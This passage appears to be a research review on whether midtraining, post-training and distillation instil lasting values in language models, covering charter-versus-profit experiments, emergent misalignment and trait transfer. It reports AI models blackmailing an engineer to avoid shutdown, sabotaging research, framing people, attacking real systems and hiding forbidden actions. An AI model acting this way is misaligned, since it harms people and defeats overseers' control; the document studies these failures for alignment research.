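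Midtraining determined which motive the model learned from these ambiguous examples. GLM-4.5-Air, a language model of about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after midtraining on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. After midtraining on documents about profit instead, it chose the profitable ship 92% of the time. Developers hope midtraining will have this effect, because real post-training data are also consistent with more than one motive.

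The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the other motive. The model midtrained on the charter now followed it only 13% of the time, and the one midtrained on profit chose profit 46% of the time.

Just 164 informative examples were enough to overcome the bias the model had acquired from 190 million tokens of midtraining. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives, so they did not favor the charter, while profit-seeking fitted all 8,192. Similarly, in the diagonal linear network, one example containing only feature B was enough to remove the inherited preference for feature A.

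This sensitivity is worrying mainly because post-training data contain mistakes. If a careless grader sometimes rewards a profitable breach of the rules, those few rewards could outweigh everything about the rules in the model's earlier training. The sensitivity also helps developers, since 164 good examples considerably weakened an inherited profit motive.

A developer might not notice the change. In ordinary conversation, responses from the two charter models, one fine-tuned with the 164 conflicting examples and one without, showed equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often.

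Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining could cover rules that fine-tuning leaves out. The midtraining documents described all seven clauses of the charter, but the fine-tuning examples needed only five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time after midtraining on the charter, compared with 19% for a control model. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Those gains shrank when the team replaced stories of dispatchers obeying the two clauses with general descriptions. So part of the benefit came from demonstrations within the documents, whereas developers would most like midtraining to work for behaviour they cannot demonstrate.

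### Why reinforcement learning used the midtrained motive less

In a version of the experiment on Gemma 4, the charter model was 34 percentage points more likely than a control model to follow the charter after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments. When reinforcement learning without written reasoning replaced supervised fine-tuning, the difference was only 8 points, and all the models came to favour profit slightly.

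The comparison does not establish why. One possible reason is that both motives earned the same reward, so reinforcement learning strengthened whichever rule the model could already apply most reliably. Comparing five prices is easier than checking a list of clauses, especially for a model that has to answer immediately.

Written reasoning did not solve the problem. At first, models that reasoned before choosing followed the charter somewhat more often, but 256 steps of reinforcement learning slightly reduced this advantage. Some quoted the charter word for word, used it to narrow down the ships, and then chose the profitable one anyway. They had kept their knowledge of the charter, but it had less effect on the decision.

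### A value that faded and one that lasted

Fine-tuning on an unrelated subject may erode a value learned in midtraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents in which respected institutions treat animal welfare as part of doing their work well. The documents contained no instructions to care about animals. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for one trained on compassionate answers to questions. It also became more compassionate towards people. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training.

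The documents provided 5.12 million tokens on the subject and the answers only 0.19 million, so comparing 77% with 40% is not a fair test of the two formats. The main comparison also started from a model that had already been post-trained, whereas midtraining usually comes before post-training. Elsewhere, Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe the effect as surviving later fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with its disappearance after 5,000 examples.

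Anthropic had better results with its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on fictional stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in a test scenario where an AI learns that it is about to be shut down and finds compromising information about the engineer responsible. In a separate set of runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

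That reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas Baines and colleagues used examples that conflicted with their documents. The two results are compatible if midtraining mostly determines behaviour that post-training leaves open. In that case, midtraining works well when later stages reward the same behaviour or don't address it, and badly when they reward something else, even occasionally.

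The results from stories are harder to reconcile with earlier work. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including classic novels rewritten with a kind AI companion, but it helped far less than their documents about specific dilemmas. They suggest that their models may have been too small to apply a lesson from everyday fiction to a high-stakes choice. Kutasov and colleagues used more capable models and stories that spelled out the characters' reasons, but they don't know which features of the stories were necessary.

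### Post-training that teaches reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also investigated why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. Nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of conversations without agentic tool use. The team concluded that in agent tasks the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

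They first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in which the AI always behaved well. The average rate of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instruction before training. The AI behaved just as well in these examples as in the earlier ones, but it also explained its reasons. Training on them reduced the rate to 3%.

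The most efficient data consisted of conversations, very unlike the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced the rate to about 1%, while the test-like scenarios took roughly 85 million tokens to do the same. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19%.

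Kutasov and colleagues think that reasons generalise better than actions do. A model that learns only "don't blackmail this engineer" has little guidance for cases that don't involve an engineer. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasons, because rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways. Either way, a small amount of post-training changed behaviour in situations very different from the training examples, which is evidence against the claim that post-training cannot reliably alter inherited behaviour. It is less certain whether the change lasts, because the team tested this more thoroughly for the documents than for the advice.

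Later experience at the same company has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These observations are compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tested a handful of scenarios and say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

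Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide other evidence for broad effects in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise post-training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

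### How far narrow misalignment spreads

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples of one kind, such as bad medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If pretraining on good examples gave a model a robustly good character, that character should limit how far the misbehavior spreads.

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, and all four became broadly misaligned. The model pretrained on stories of good AIs did no better than the others. After being fine-tuned to recommend risky investments, it produced text advocating absolute censorship.

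*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) did find an effect of pretraining, in a small network trained on an artificial language. Every task in the language had two acceptable answers, one of which was arbitrarily labelled misaligned. The researchers varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining, trained the network to always give the aligned answer, and then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer to one task on one subject.

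On the hardest task, raising the misaligned share of pretraining from about a third to 100% roughly doubled the spread of misalignment to other subjects, from 7% to 15%. Stronger misalignment in the fine-tuned subject doesn't fully explain this increase, because the spread also grew as a fraction of that misalignment, from 20% to 37%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%.

So pretraining can leave a difference that alignment training hides and later fine-tuning reveals. It is unclear how much this matters for real models, because the answers had no moral content and the team changed most of the pretraining data, whereas Tice and colleagues changed about 1% of it. Protection against emergent misalignment might need a much larger change than anyone has tried on ordinary text.

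### Training a fresh network on an older model's outputs

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher. If the student starts from random weights, it inherits none of the teacher's circuits, and the teacher can influence it only through the outputs used in training. By the data-processing inequality, any tendency of the teacher that does not affect those outputs cannot reach the student.

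Distilling the fine-tuned network into a fresh one could remove something like the box detector, which survived fine-tuning because no clean picture ever activated it. If the fresh network were trained only on the fine-tuned network's answers to clean pictures, nothing in its training would lead it to develop a box detector. Distillation would also lose any good trait that the chosen prompts didn't bring out.

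In practice, developers often start the student from an existing model, and the student can then still pick up the teacher's traits. Askin and colleagues made a version of Llama 3.1 8B misaligned and used it to teach an ordinary copy of the same model. The teacher gave misaligned answers 83% of the time. Students trained on its responses to harmless prompts did so 58% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model, even though the team had filtered out every response that looked misaligned.

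The teacher did not even have to write the training text. In one experiment, the text consisted of correct solutions to mathematics problems, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. Even so, 22% of the trained student's answers about medicine and sport were misaligned.

The shared starting point probably helps to explain this. The teacher's weights reproduce its probabilities exactly and are close to the student's starting weights, so imitating the teacher on any subject can move the student towards the teacher's weights as a whole. A network with random weights does not start near weights that reproduce those probabilities, so it should be less open to this kind of transfer, but Askin and colleagues did not test one. Such a network would still learn any tendency that plainly affects the teacher's text.

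Conversely, when an aligned teacher taught misaligned students on harmless prompts, the students returned almost to the original model's level of alignment. Distillation passes on whatever character the teacher has, so a developer needs good reason to trust the teacher before using it to replace an untrustworthy inheritance.

Ordinary pretraining now includes some distillation too. Tice and colleagues used six language models to write their synthetic documents, and the models trained on those documents may have learned the writers' habits along with the intended lesson.

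### Compute, lost ability and early commitment

Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from scratch at about $35,000. Their synthetic text cost only around $500 per billion tokens. Training from scratch would cost vastly more at the scale of a leading company's models, and distillation into new weights would also be expensive. Adding documents to midtraining avoids most of this expense.

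Models trained on the documents about good AIs also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven general benchmarks. Some tests showed larger losses. Accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74% when the documents were included throughout pretraining, but only to 83% when they were added late. Each condition was run only once, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the documents caused.

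A less obvious drawback is that developers have to choose the values before they can see how the finished assistant will behave. They can test a base model, but its score may be a poor guide. Tice and colleagues trained one model with text about good AIs added throughout and another with it added only at the end. These models scored 9% and 1% respectively before post-training, and both scored 9% afterwards. Before post-training, the model with text about bad AIs added throughout did worse than the one trained on ordinary text, but after post-training it did clearly better.

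If the values turn out to be wrong, developers can correct a mistake in a post-training dataset in days, while one spread through pretraining may mean starting again or trying to train over it. Training over it is risky because long pretraining can make a model easier to damage. This favours putting the most general and least disputed values, such as honesty, in early and leaving detailed rules to stages that developers can redo.
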